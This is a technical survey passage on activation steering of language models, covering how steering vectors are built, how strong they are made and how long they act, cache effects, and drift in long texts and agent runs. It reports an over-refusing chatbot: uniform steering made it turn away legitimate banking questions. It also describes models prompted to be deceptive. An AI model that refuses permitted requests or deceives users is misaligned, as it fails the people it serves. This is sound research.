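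*Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) tries to limit the damage from excessive steering by checking whether the steered output is plausible, much as the threshold does for classifier-free guidance. Its benchmarks include long lists and collections of documents, which test whether the model still follows an instruction when the input is long. This is easier in one respect than following it throughout a long output, because the model's own mistakes don't accumulate in the input.

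Another way to raise the prompt's share is to shrink the rest of the context. *Rhea* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps lasting instructions at the front of the context and compresses each old reply into a few vectors, for example eight. If nine finished sections of the lighthouse guide shrank from 11,700 tokens to 72 vectors, a 200-token request would have a uniform share of about 13% at the end of the tenth section, instead of 1.5%.

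This approach has been tested on conversations averaging more than 60 turns, far longer than those in the attention-boost experiments. Hong and colleagues report a gain of about one point on a ten-point scale across their benchmarks. The model needed fine-tuning to read the compressed replies. The system restores the full text of earlier turns that closely resemble the current query, so if the guide has started on shipwrecks, a request for more about ships could bring back the whole digression.

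### Computation and access

Each forward pass is one run of the network to predict the next token.

| Method | Forward passes per token | Access | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier-free guidance | Two | Full next-token probabilities from both runs | A second KV cache for the continuation |
| Split-softmax | One | Weights and attention code | The prompt's share must be computed in every head |
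| Constant or growing boost | One | Weights and attention code | Tuning the strength |
| PASTA | One | Weights and attention code | Choosing heads on example tasks |
| SpotLight | One | Weights and attention code | The prompt's share must be computed in every head |
| PRISM-Delta | One | Weights and the key vectors | 3 to 8 minutes of preparation per model, then tuning |
| Rhea | One, plus passes to compress replies | Weights | Fine-tuning, and a small model to recognise instructions |

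Classifier-free guidance nearly doubles the computation, though the two runs can proceed in parallel. Sanchez and colleagues compared it with using the same computation to run a model twice the size. They found no significant difference on five of nine benchmarks, and each method did better on two of the other four. Guidance is therefore most attractive to someone who has spare computing time but not enough memory for a larger model.

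A constant boost is the easiest attention method to add. Many implementations accept a number to add to each score, but fast attention code often doesn't store the individual weights, so measuring the prompt's share is awkward. The boost can also cover a single sentence of the prompt. For the lighthouse guide, that would be the sentence stating the goal, because boosting the instruction to end with a safety checklist could produce a checklist on every page.

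## Building a topic steering vector and setting its strength

Unlike an attention boost, which can only strengthen what the prompt already contains, a steering vector supplies the topic itself. A program adds the same vector to the residual stream at every generated token, so its strength is the same on page 30 as on page 1. The effect on the text may still change, and few experiments have produced texts long enough to show whether it does.

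### From two sets of texts to one vector

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Collect pairs of short texts, one on topic and one off topic.
2. Run the model on each text and record the residual stream at one layer.
3. Average the on-topic activations, average the off-topic ones, and subtract the second average from the first. The result is the steering vector v.
4. During generation, replace the residual stream h at that layer with h + λv for each new token, where λ is the strength.
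5. Repeat with other layers and strengths, and compare the outputs.

Suppose the residual stream had only three entries. If the on-topic average is (2.0, 0.5, 1.0) and the off-topic average is (0.8, 0.5, 1.6), the steering vector is their difference, (1.2, 0, −0.6). The middle entry cancels because both sets of text share whatever it encodes, perhaps that the text is in English. At λ = 0.5, the program adds (0.6, 0, −0.3) at every token.

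The number of pairs can be small. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) built each topic vector from 49 pairs. Each pair contrasted a description of the wanted topic with a description of one of 49 other topics.

Any consistent difference between the on-topic and off-topic texts ends up in the vector. If the on-topic texts are lighthouse manuals and the off-topic ones are shipwreck stories, the vector will encode instructions versus narrative as well as maintenance versus wrecks. A model steered with it might write numbered steps for surviving a shipwreck. Vechtomova, French and colleagues (2026) dealt with a similar problem in *Activation Steering for Creative Estrangement*, when they steered stories towards the dreamlike manner of two film directors. For one type of vector, both sides of each pair were equally literary and differed only in whether something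 impossible happened. The equivalent for lighthouse maintenance would be to pair a story about a keeper repairing a lamp with a story about a wreck, and instructions for cleaning a lens with instructions for launching a lifeboat.

Even a well-made vector may work less well on the real task than on texts like those it came from. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) found this for writing preferences when they moved from example texts to summaries and emails, in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*. Adding several vectors at once also weakened each trait in the output, so separate vectors for topic, tone and spelling could easily interfere with one another.

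### Choosing a layer and a strength

Some tests can narrow down the choice of layer before the model generates anything. Vechtomova and colleagues computed a vector at each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. The differences from individual pairs were most similar in direction at layer 13. This similarity was a better guide than the size of the difference between the two averages, which was largest in the last layers only because activations are larger there.

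Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Large Language Models Through Concept Activation Vectors*, instead trained a classifier at each layer to tell the two sets of activations apart. When they steered the sentiment of film reviews, success peaked just after the tenth layer and then declined, roughly in line with the classifier's accuracy. Steering every layer is also possible and avoids the search for the best one.

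The size of the push depends on both λ and the length of the vector v. If the program first rescales v to length 1, λ equals the length of the push, so values of λ can be compared across vectors within one model. They still don't carry over to other models. In the experiments by Vechtomova and colleagues, the text changed abruptly when λ reached 7.5 to 8 in Llama 3.1 8B, but at 4 to 6 in Mistral 7B.

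It is also unclear whether larger models are easier to steer. Braun and colleagues found that larger models responded more strongly and lost less quality. But Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) found in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* that the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 consistently gave better results than the 32-billion-parameter version. Changing the model therefore requires a new sweep.

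To set the strength for the lighthouse guide, one could generate the same three sections at six strengths, starting from zero. A judge that sees the request would score how well each section stays on topic and meets the goal, and a program would record length and repeated phrases. The best setting is probably the weakest one that gives most of the possible improvement in the judge's scores. The test sections should be as long as the real ones, since some failures appear only after a few hundred tokens.

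### A ready-made feature and the Golden Gate Bridge

Instead of collecting pairs, one can look for the topic in a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Many of these directions, called features, correspond to something a person can name, such as sarcasm or a particular landmark. In the procedure that *Mind the Coherence Gap* describes, one finds the feature, raises or lowers its value as the model runs, often by a constant, and observes how the output changes.

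The best-known case is from May 2024, when Anthropic briefly let the public talk to a version of Claude in which it had turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* explains that the company did this without a system prompt or fine-tuning. Willison, in *Golden Gate Claude*, asked the model to name a pet pelican. Its first suggestion was "Golden Gate", and the reason given was the bird's "striking orange color and beautiful suspension cables". The model also included the bridge in a chocolate recipe.

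A topic classifier would rate this model as almost perfectly on topic, but it failed at the user's goal, which was to get a name for a pelican. Steering with a lighthouse feature could damage the guide in a similar way. It would promote the romance in the lamp room as much as the maintenance schedule, and it might put a lighthouse into the explanation of how an air compressor works. A dictionary is also more likely to contain a feature for lighthouses than one for teaching a new keeper to service them. For a topic this specific, a vector built from pairs seems the better choice.

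### Topical focus in news summaries

Braun and colleagues provide the most detailed test of topic steering. They used NEWTS, a collection of news articles that each come with two human summaries, one for each of the article's two main topics. The experiments included vectors for 50 topics, 13 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, and steering strengths from −5 to 5. In each setting, the model had to write three sentences about each of 250 articles.

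The table gives topic scores for the smallest Llama model, which has 1 billion parameters. The first column of scores is the average of four measures. The second shows just one of them, a topic model's estimate of how much of the summary belongs to the topic.

| Setting | Average topic score | Topic model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Steering away, λ = −2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Steering away, λ = −1 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
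| Neutral prompt | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Prompt that asks for the topic | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Steering, λ = 1 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Steering, λ = 2 | 0.25 | 0.39 |

At λ = 1, steering did about as well as asking for the topic in the prompt. At λ = 2 it did much better, but the writing begins to suffer at around this strength. By λ = 5, scores had fallen because the text broke down.

The usable range of λ is narrow, at least when steering towards simple or complex language rather than a topic. A judge model rated fluency at 0.98 out of 1 without steering, 0.93 at λ = 1, 0.69 at λ = 1.5 and 0.45 at λ = 2. Its ratings for faithfulness to the article fell more slowly, from 0.93 to 0.69 at λ = 2.

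All four topic measures depend on the words in the summary. Strong steering tends to make the model repeat the topic's vocabulary, so some of the gain at λ = 2 may be spurious.

In Gemma 3 12B, combining a prompt that asked for the topic with a steering vector moved the focus further than either did alone. For sentiment in the same model, a steering strength of 0.5 with a matching prompt had about the same effect as 1.5 without one. Adding a prompt therefore allows weaker steering, which does less harm to the text. Above a strength of about 1, though, the combination damaged topic-focused summaries more than steering alone did.

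The task was also easier than writing a guide in one respect, because the article in the context already contained the wanted topic and the model only had to select the right parts of it.

### Adapting the strength to the input

A bank's chatbot should answer questions about accounts but decline to discuss football. In *EnSToM*, Suh, Jeon and colleagues (2025) tried to produce this kind of behavior in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat with a steering vector. They tested it on 550 on-topic questions and 550 distractors (questions outside the chatbot's assigned task).

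| Method | Distractors refused | On-topic questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 28% | 94% |
| Same strength for every question | 80% | 70% |
| Strength scaled by entropy | 71% | 90% |

Uniform steering made the chatbot turn away many customers with legitimate questions. This happened because both sides of each pair answered the same distractor, one with a refusal and the other with a helpful reply. The difference between them therefore encodes refusal but nothing about banking, and adding it to every reply makes refusal more likely whatever the question.

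Suh and colleagues' solution was to make the strength depend on how uncertain the model is partway through its layers. The program has the model generate two tokens and converts the activations at layer 16 into token probabilities. It then computes the entropy H of those probabilities. Distractors tended to have lower entropy there than on-topic questions, so the strength falls as H rises:

C = 1.5 / (1 + exp(5 · (H − 7.5)))

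As entropy rises from 7 to 8, the strength falls steeply but smoothly from 1.39, which is close to the maximum, to 0.11.

The average of the two success rates was 80%, compared with 75% for uniform steering. With Ministral 8B, the method raised refusals of distractors from 25% to 63% and lowered answers to on-topic questions from 98% to 91%. However, some distractors and on-topic questions have similar entropies, so the formula can steer in the wrong cases. The threshold and the layer also have to be set by hand. At layer 19 of the Llama model, the pattern was reversed, and distractors had higher entropy.

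This differs from keeping the guide on topic, because the distractor comes from a user in a single message and the model should decline it. When the guide drifts from fog signals to a shipwreck, the model is following its own text, so there is no request to refuse and a refusal vector would be useless. The problem with uniform steering could recur, however, since steering strong enough to end a digression may be far too strong for a page that is already about the lamp.

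Zhang and colleagues calculate the strength from a classifier instead. Their method, GCAV, trains a logistic classifier on activations from about 100 pairs of prompts, and uses the direction that separates the two classes as the steering vector. If w and b are the classifier's weights and offset, an activation e has the score s = w·e + b, and a higher score means a higher probability that the output will contain the concept. To reach a target score s₀ with the smallest possible push, the strength must be

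ε = (s₀ − s) / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. If the score is already at or above the target, the strength is zero. Suppose the target is a probability of 90%, which corresponds to s₀ = 2.2, and ‖w‖ = 2. An activation with s = −1 needs a push of 1.6, while one with s = 3 gets none.

The evidence for topic control consists mostly of sample answers from Llama-2-7b-chat. When asked to introduce a building, the model described a children's museum when steered towards "child" and a stadium when steered towards "sports". As with the pelican, steering also added the topic where it made no sense. When asked how to make a bomb, the model steered towards sports still refused, but it warned against making a bomb "or any other dangerous sports equipment".

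In the one numerical test, Zhang and colleagues raised the strength of the sports vector while holding the vectors for sentiment and formality fixed. The text became steadily more about sports. ActAdd, an older method with a preset strength, hardly changed the topic but disturbed sentiment and formality. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their outputs were gradually turning from film reviews into discussions of sport, which would mean that the steering pulled the text away from its task.

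### What happens when the push is too strong

*Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering* (2026) catalogued the failures of vectors built by subtracting averages. It tested seven behaviours relevant to alignment on Llama 3.1 8B and distinguished repetition collapse, where the output gets stuck repeating itself, from truncation collapse, where it breaks off. Collapse was abrupt, and how easily it happened depended on the behaviour and on whether the vector was added or subtracted. A safe strength for steering towards maintenance is therefore a poor guide to a safe strength for steering away from shipwrecks.

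Truncation could easily go unnoticed in a drift measurement that doesn't also record the length of each section.

Vechtomova and colleagues also saw a sudden change. When they raised the strength from 7.5 to 8, coherence fell from 3.8 to about 2.7 on a five-point scale, while the strangeness they wanted rose from 2.5 to 3.5. At lower strengths, the vector mostly made the prose more ornate. A sweep with widely spaced strengths could miss such a change, so testing a few values close to the chosen one is worthwhile.

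As steering strength increases, the text may become false before it collapses. Braun and colleagues describe a model that first invents facts to suit the steering, such as happy events that were not in the article, and at higher strengths repeats words associated with the vector. Invention was more common when steering for sentiment than for readability, presumably because sentiment concerns content. Topic also concerns content, so a steered guide might well describe maintenance that real fog signals don't need.

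Deshpande and colleagues also found that outputs became less diverse as the strength increased, both within and across responses. Ten sections written with the same vector might all be on topic but resemble one another too closely.

The effect of steering can also accumulate over a long text. Each steered token adds keys and values to the KV cache that already reflect the vector, and later tokens attend to these while being steered themselves. A constant strength that works in a one-paragraph test may therefore be too high for a chapter. Vechtomova and colleagues report that constant strength made passages repetitive before they reached 400 tokens, so they reduced it smoothly to zero over the first 200, an example of the timing methods covered in the next section.

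### Attention that goes to the wrong tokens

Steering can also make a model overlook information it needs. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, studied this in query-space steering, which adds a vector r to the attention queries instead of the residual stream. The attention score of each earlier token j then changes by

λ · (r · kⱼ) / √d

where kⱼ is the token's key and d the length of the vectors. If the change were the same for every token, the softmax would cancel it. In practice it differs from token to token, so attention moves.

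Suppose an attention head gives 60% of its attention to the pressure limit stated in the previous section. If steering lowers the limit's attention score by 1 relative to everything else, that share drops to 36%. The model may then write the wrong limit or none at all. In one of Luo and colleagues' examples, a steered model wrote that a problem did not give the price of a pizza when the problem did give it.

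In the researchers' tests, fewer than 30 of about 250 tokens received 80% of the attention. Stronger steering more often moved attention away from these tokens. Ordinary query-space steering cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 75% to 23%. The researchers' method, SKOP, removes the parts of the steering vector that shift attention from important tokens to unimportant ones. It kept accuracy at 67% and retained over 95% of the steering effect. These accuracy losses are probably near the upper end, because the researchers chose steering strengths to maximize the steering effect.

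In a shorter ICML abstract, Luo and colleagues attribute the damage from activation steering in general to rerouted attention, but the analysis supports this only for query-space steering. A vector added to the residual stream changes queries, keys, values and the rest of each layer at once, so the cause is harder to isolate. Residual-stream steering did at least as much damage in the same mathematics test, with accuracy of 14%, but it was applied at every layer.

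Luo and colleagues also tested longer contexts. The model had to find a fact in a long text, and they used only the vector to steer it towards putting its answer in quotation marks.

| Measure | Method | 1,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used quotation marks | Query-space steering | 89% | 66% | 36% |
| Used quotation marks | SKOP | 85% | 80% | 72% |
| Found the fact | No steering | 100% | 100% | 98% |
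| Found the fact | Query-space steering | 100% | 89% | 73% |
| Found the fact | SKOP | 100% | 95% | 88% |

The vector's effect therefore varied even though its size was constant. Query-space steering acts only through attention, so a growing context could weaken it much as it weakens a prompt. A residual-stream vector might weaken less, because it also acts directly on the current token. The test used one model and one formatting rule, and the long text was the model's input, not its output.

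### How short most of the tested texts were

Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), notes that most evaluations of steering use multiple-choice questions. According to Deshpande and colleagues, most earlier studies stopped generation before 128 tokens. Those that let the model write freely did not go much further:

| Study | What the vector changed | Length of output |
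|---|---|---|
| Braun and colleagues | Topic of news summaries | Up to 150 tokens |
| Suh and colleagues | Refusal of off-topic questions | One reply |
| Zhang and colleagues | Topic of chatbot answers | One reply |
| Deshpande and colleagues | Toxicity, false claims and flattery | 256 tokens |
| Vechtomova and colleagues | Strangeness of stories | Up to 400 tokens |

The best evidence on topic steering comes from texts about 1% as long as the lighthouse guide, which has about 13,000 tokens. Success at that length shows that a vector can set a topic, which a prompt can usually do too, but not that the vector can keep the text on topic after the prompt has lost much of its influence.

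*Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (late 2026) had a model continue a story from its own earlier passages while steering the story to follow an arc named after the Beaufort scale of wind strength. Narrative drift was common with every method, steered or not. Incoherent language increased most with static steering. Steered stories also sometimes lapsed into the voice of a chatbot, and one gave the number of a suicide helpline. The vector targeted the arc rather than the plot, so this is not a fair test of a topic vector, but it does suggest that controlling one property of a long story won't stop the others from drifting.

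*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It steered Qwen3-8B towards five concepts through 20 turns of conversation, with replies of up to 300 tokens, or about 6,000 tokens in all. After the first turn, the user's messages referred back to the conversation without naming its subject. The share of replies that expressed the concept rose from 95% to 98% with the paper's own method, CCS. The share that both expressed the concept and were fluent fell from 93% to 80% with CCS, from 52% to 37% with a rival steering method, and from 91% to 71% with a system prompt. By the end, at least 18% of the CCS replies expressed the concept but were not fluent.

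CCS therefore held the concept for the whole conversation, but the quality of the writing declined, perhaps partly because the steering strength was chosen using first replies alone. Follow-up questions about the established subject helped keep the model on topic, and a model writing a guide in one go gets no such help.

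## How long a steering vector should act

A program can add a steering vector at every token, gradually reduce its strength, apply it only at selected tokens, or apply it once at the start. Constant steering keeps the vector's influence from being diluted as the text grows, but its side effects may build up through the KV cache. Steering only at the start avoids that build-up, but its influence could fade much as a prompt's does.

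The choice of tokens also limits how strong the vector can be. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) set a maximum strength for each choice, based on when the output became corrupted.

| Tokens steered | Gemma | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt token | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token only | 50 | 80 |
| Every output token | 50 | 80 |
| Every prompt and output token | 3 | 3 |

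Steering the whole output had the same limit as steering one token, which suggests that harm does not simply add up from token to token. Steering the whole prompt lowered the limit sharply, perhaps because the model could no longer process the request properly.

### Why one token might be enough

Zhu and Zhu's method, Prefix Steering, steers only the last token of the prompt, or that token and a few after it. They argue theoretically that steering one token can, under certain conditions, have the same effect on attention as adding a word to the prompt.

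Suppose an attention head gives the last prompt token a weight of 2, before the weights are rescaled to add up to one, and that this token's value is 10. (Real values are vectors.) Adding a prompt word with a weight of 1 and a value of 40 would bring the total weight to 3 and the weighted sum of the values to 2 × 10 + 1 × 40 = 60. Steering can produce the same totals without the new word if it changes the last token's weight to 3 and its value to 20. This requires a direction in the residual stream that changes the token's weight without changing its value, so that the two can be adjusted separately.

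The proof covers one attention head in one layer and assumes that the other tokens' representations and the continuation are the same in both cases. In real generation, steering also changes the activations in later layers, the representations of later tokens and the words the model generates. A vector that produces a match in one head also may not produce one in the others.

Longer prompts are harder for a steering vector to imitate. The match is exact for one later query and for others that differ from it only in certain directions. Each extra prompt token can rule out one more direction, so in a head with 128 dimensions, a 200-token request could rule out all of them, leaving an exact match only for that one query. In tests on OLMo 3 7B, errors tended to grow with the number of prompt tokens or steered tokens, which is consistent with this. The argument therefore applies better to an added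 word such as "politely" than to the full lighthouse request.

A second result is that, to imitate steering many tokens at strength λ, the strength at one token should be λ times the ratio of the attention on all those tokens to the attention on that one. If each token gets equal attention, steering 128 tokens at a strength of 0.1 corresponds to steering one at 12.8. Imitating the same steering across a 13,000-token guide would require a strength of 1,300 at one token, but the largest strength in the paper's behavioural tests was 10. If steering one token does keep a whole guide on topic, something other than attention to that token is probably responsible.

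The experiments used ordinary differences of averages instead of the vectors that the theorem constructs. The two kinds of vector pointed only partly in the same direction, so the theorem motivates the method more than it explains the results.

### What the experiments measured

Zhu and Zhu tested Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion.

| Task | What the judge model checked | Maximum length in tokens |
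|---|---|---|
| Safety | Whether the reply gave harmful help | 512 |
| Sentiment | Whether the reply was clearly positive | 512 |
| Politeness | Whether the reply was courteous | 512 |
| Boxed answer | The last line of a mathematics solution | 4,096 |
| Plain-text answer | The last line of a mathematics solution | 4,096 |

They compared steering one token, five tokens and the whole output. They tested strengths of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the typical norm of the residual stream, and the setting they chose had to keep at least 80% of the unsteered model's accuracy on a tuning set. They measured accuracy on exam questions for the first three tasks and on the mathematics problems themselves for the other two.

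Steering one or five tokens often kept much of the control that full steering gave and usually preserved more accuracy, though full steering gave stronger control in some cases. The comparison may be a little unfair to full steering, because each strength tested was ten times the one before, and it might have done better at a setting in between. A model can also be expected to answer exam questions well when steering stops before the first word of its answer.

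None of the tasks tested whether a text stays on topic over thousands of tokens. The two formatting tasks came closest in length, but the judge checked only the last line. A lighthouse guide could drift into twenty pages about shipwrecks and still pass such a test if it ended with the right safety checklist. Zhu and Zhu call for tests on longer texts and on tasks that need control at several stages.

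### Starting strongly and tapering off

Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, reduced the strength of steering from one token to the next:

αₜ = α / (1 + ωt)ᵏ

where t counts the tokens generated so far. With α = 400, ω = 0.5 and k = 3, the strength is 400 at the first token, 50 at the third and less than 2 at the eleventh. The vector was a sparse-autoencoder feature connected with step-by-step reasoning. When the strength stayed constant and high, the model wrote "Since Since Since" and never solved the problem. Slower decay, with k = 1 or 2, also gave worse results than k = 3 or 4.

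With the fast decay, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 22% to 52%. Starting the answer with the word "to", without steering, also gave 52%. The vector seems to have done little more than set the opening word, after which the model continued the solution from its own text.

For rules that apply to every word, such as writing in lowercase, Xie kept the strength constant. A topic is between these cases because it partly sustains itself but can change at any paragraph.

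Zhu and Zhu also compared short prefixes with gradual schedules, including an exponential one that falls below 2% of its initial strength after 512 tokens. The gradual schedules sometimes gave more control, but they did not consistently improve both control and accuracy. In a 13,000-token guide, the exponential schedule would have little effect after the first page or two, so it would be nearly the same as steering only at the start.

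### Steering again at every paragraph break

*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) aimed to stop reasoning models from rechecking their work so often. It added the steering vector only at paragraph breaks, which made up 3% to 5% of all tokens, or about 36 breaks per answer.

Vitenko tested whether the effect faded by running Qwen3-1.7B on 120 questions, mostly school mathematics, and counting paragraphs whose first sentence contained a marker of doubt such as "Wait".

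| Paragraphs | No steering | Steering | Random vector of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st to 5th | 16.0% | 0.0% | 16.2% |
| 6th to 10th | 41.8% | 0.4% | 40.2% |
| 31st to 50th | 46.8% | 0.0% | 43.1% |

The effect was as strong in the last group as in the first. Repetition also did not increase, so side effects did not appear to build up.

A second test measured how much the edits affected later tokens through the cache. Vitenko ran the same 789 finished answers (1.93 million tokens) through the model twice, once with steering and once without. Right after a steered break, the probability of the next token typically differed by a factor of 793 between the two runs. Steering could affect all other tokens only through the cache, and 99.1% of their probabilities changed by less than about 20%.

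Steering therefore lasted because the program kept applying the vector, and each application affected almost only the next token. The remaining 0.9% is still about 22 tokens per answer, and a single unlucky word can start a digression in a guide. But this effect is small compared with the one at the breaks.

Steering at paragraph breaks might also work for the lighthouse guide, but probably less well than it did for doubt, which shows up in the first sentence after the break. The guide can start describing a shipwreck in the middle of a paragraph on fog signals.

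Repeated steering also lowered accuracy on competition problems by 3 to 7 points at every model size, from 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. At full strength, the smallest model switched into Chinese in 37% of its attempts at these problems. The stability test did not capture either effect.

### When steered states pile up in the cache

*Improving Activation Steering*, the project page for a May 2026 study, reports a much worse result from steering Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct towards various personas in multi-turn conversations. Single replies could look good, but coherence deteriorated from turn to turn, with an average drift of −18.6. The model stayed stable in the same test when it was given a system prompt instead of steering, so conversation length alone doesn't explain the decline. The study attributes it to KV-cache contamination, its term for the build-up of steered states that later tokens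 continue to attend to.

The proposed remedy, GCAD, first measures what a system prompt contributes to the output of attention. It then adds a smaller contribution of the same kind to that output, with a gate that sets how much each token receives. GCAD reduced the average coherence drift to −1.9 and raised expression of the persona at the tenth turn from 78.0% to 93.1%.

GCAD changes the text as well as the stored states, so these figures don't prove that the cache caused the loss of coherence. If standard steering makes the first few replies slightly odd or repetitive, the model may continue that way even with a clean cache. One could separate the two effects by recomputing the cache from the whole conversation, without the vector, before each new turn. If coherence recovered, the stored states would have been the cause.

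### The cache or the text already written

The setups differ in ways that could easily account for the opposite results.

| | Prefix Steering | VERS | Contamination study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens steered | One or five at the start | 3% to 5%, at paragraph breaks | Every generated token |
| Property | Safety, tone, format of the last line | Doubt at the start of a paragraph | Persona |
| Length | Up to 4,096 tokens | Up to 6,144 tokens in the fading test | At least ten turns |
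| Later outcome | The behaviour often lasted | Neither fading nor build-up | Coherence declined |

In VERS, at least 95% of the cached states came from tokens that the program had not steered directly, whereas standard steering alters all the states from the model's own replies. The cache could therefore be harmless in VERS but harmful with standard steering.

When a steering vector is applied only once, early on, its effect could persist through the cache, the generated text, or both. Zhu and Zhu leave the question open. The text explains refusals well, because an opening "Sorry" largely determines what follows. It explains final-answer formats less well, because a page of algebra gives little indication of whether the answer will be in a box. For these formats, the altered state of the last prompt token may well matter, although its influence should be diluted as the text grows.

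*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) deliberately uses the cache to steer. After the model has read the prompt, the method changes the stored keys and values of one token in each layer, once. The altered entry then affects later tokens through attention. The paper argues that a single edit avoids the build-up that comes from steering at every step, but the altered entry would be one of 13,000 sharing each later token's attention.

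Once steering stops, a topic probably persists mainly through the text already written, as French seemed to in Xiang's test. If so, steering briefly at the start would help with the first page but do little against a later digression.

A steering vector can also persist across layers, which is different from persisting across tokens. A vector added at layer 8 stays in that token's residual stream while later layers add their own results, but it may have no effect on the next page of text. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) studied translation into Spanish and changing verbs to the past tense. They took the activation that the model produces when it does the task correctly and inserted it at the last prompt token. Inserting it at one layer had less than 2% of the effect of inserting the matching activations at that layer and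 all later ones. The steering vectors that worked at one layer were 77 and 26 times as long as the natural change. These results show how hard it is for an edit at one layer to affect the answer, but they don't measure how many tokens the effect lasts.

Another of their experiments tested the effect of an edit across tokens. They trained models to write down the current state of a puzzle after each move, then changed the hidden representation of one written state without changing the visible text. In one of two puzzles, the models followed the altered state about 86% of the time at each of the next three steps. After the first step, the text itself could carry the change forward, because the models had usually written a new state based on the edit.

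### Steering only where needed

Selective steering can stay switched on for the whole text because it leaves most tokens alone. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, trained a classifier to separate activations from honest and dishonest replies, and another for compassionate and dismissive ones. During generation, their mirror method computes a score ρ for each token and compares it with the classifier's boundary m. If ρ is below m, it moves the activation along the steering direction by

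2α(m − ρ)

and otherwise does nothing. With α = 1 and a boundary of 2, a token at −1 moves by 6 and ends up at 5, as far above the boundary as it was below. A token at 1.9 moves by only 0.2.

The tests used Llama-3.3-70B with a system prompt telling it to be deceptive or dismissive. Conversations lasted five turns for honesty and ten for compassion. Uniform steering restored both traits but produced the most repetition of the three methods tested, and its responses became less coherent over the ten turns of the compassion test. The mirror method also restored both traits, with the least repetition and steady coherence.

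A gate can trigger steering unnecessarily when neutral text falls on the wrong side of the boundary. With the Llama honesty vector, ordinary exam questions scored near or below the boundary. A second selective method, which pushes every low-scoring token to a fixed target, then reduced the model's general ability. In the lighthouse guide, a sentence such as "Do this before you go on to the next step" has no particular topic, but a gate trained on maintenance and shipwrecks might still steer it.

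*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) uses a gate that varies continuously from 0 to 1 and is trained on 32 unwanted and 32 neutral sentences. For Qwen 2.5 1.5B, steering reduced a toxicity score from 25.5% to 13.7% without the gate and to 8.6% with it, under the same limits on damage to the model's other abilities. One of the paper's examples shows steering itself causing drift. The researchers steered a model away from bananas and gave it the opening "Once upon a time". The story turned into a remark about programming when they steered without the gate, but with the gate the model wrote about an old man and his children.

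Some of the benefit of selective steering may come simply from steering fewer tokens. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) steered a random fraction of tokens and kept most of the effect on toxicity and emotion, with less loss of fluency. The best steering strength rose as the fraction fell. A selective method should therefore be compared with random skipping at the same rate.

Vitenko compared skipping steering at random with skipping it when a classifier predicted that the model was about to make a useful check, and at the next three breaks. The classifier predicted these checks fairly well, but on hard problems this method saved 20% of tokens, compared with 30% for random skipping, and did not preserve more accuracy.

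For a long guide, selective steering has a clear advantage over brief steering because it can still act when a digression starts on page 30. It is unknown whether it would do so reliably, since the conversations in these tests ended after ten turns and the tests didn't measure whether the text stayed on topic.

### A switch-off test

Anyone with access to a model's weights can test how long steering needs to last for a particular topic. The test needs a request on which the unsteered model often drifts, since otherwise the text will stay on topic however long the steering lasts.

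1. Generate the first 500 tokens with steering at every token.
2. Continue the same opening to 5,000 tokens with steering still on.
3. Continue it again with steering off, but keep the existing cache.
4. Continue it a third time with steering off, after deleting the cache and processing the prompt and opening afresh without the vector.
5. Generate a separate text without any steering.
6. Score each text in windows of 500 tokens, with a judge that sees the original request, and plot the average score at each position.

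The three continuations share an opening, so any consistent difference between them must come from what happens after token 500 or from the stored states.

| Pattern after token 500 | Likely explanation | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| All three continuations stay on topic, but the unsteered text drifts | The opening text carries the topic | Steer only the opening |
| Only the version with a rebuilt cache drifts | The stored states carry the topic | Steer briefly and keep the cache |
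| Both versions drift once steering is off | The topic needs repeated steering | Steer at paragraph breaks or with a gate |
| The version with steering still on becomes worst | Side effects are building up | Steer fewer tokens or reduce the strength |

These patterns can easily appear by chance in a handful of texts. Detecting a drop from 80% to 60% in the share of on-topic windows at a given position takes roughly 80 texts per version.

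Inserting the same short paragraph about a shipwreck at token 2,500 in every version would also be a useful test of whether the steering can bring a guide back to maintenance. A text that has stayed on topic only because nothing disturbed it may continue about the shipwreck.

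## Keeping a goal through a long agent run

An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as a search or a change to a file, and the program carries it out and adds the result to the context. Throughout the run, the model has to continue from unexpected text, such as web pages, error messages and emails that nobody wrote with its goal in mind.

*Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes a cycle in which an agent sets a goal, acts, updates its working state from the feedback and compares that state with the goal. The cycle repeats on a smaller scale for every sub-goal. Drift can begin when the agent keeps comparing its work with the sub-goal but stops comparing it with the larger goal.

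Suppose an agent has to write the lighthouse guide from 300 scanned logbooks. It starts to transcribe them, finds that the software misreads old handwriting, improves the software, and then builds an index of every repair since 1880. After 400 steps, it has produced an excellent archive of lighthouse maintenance but has not written the guide. Every step was on topic, so a topic score would stay high. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly describes goal drift as emerging gradually from actions that each look plausible. A check at the end may find the drift only after the agent has spent most of its effort.

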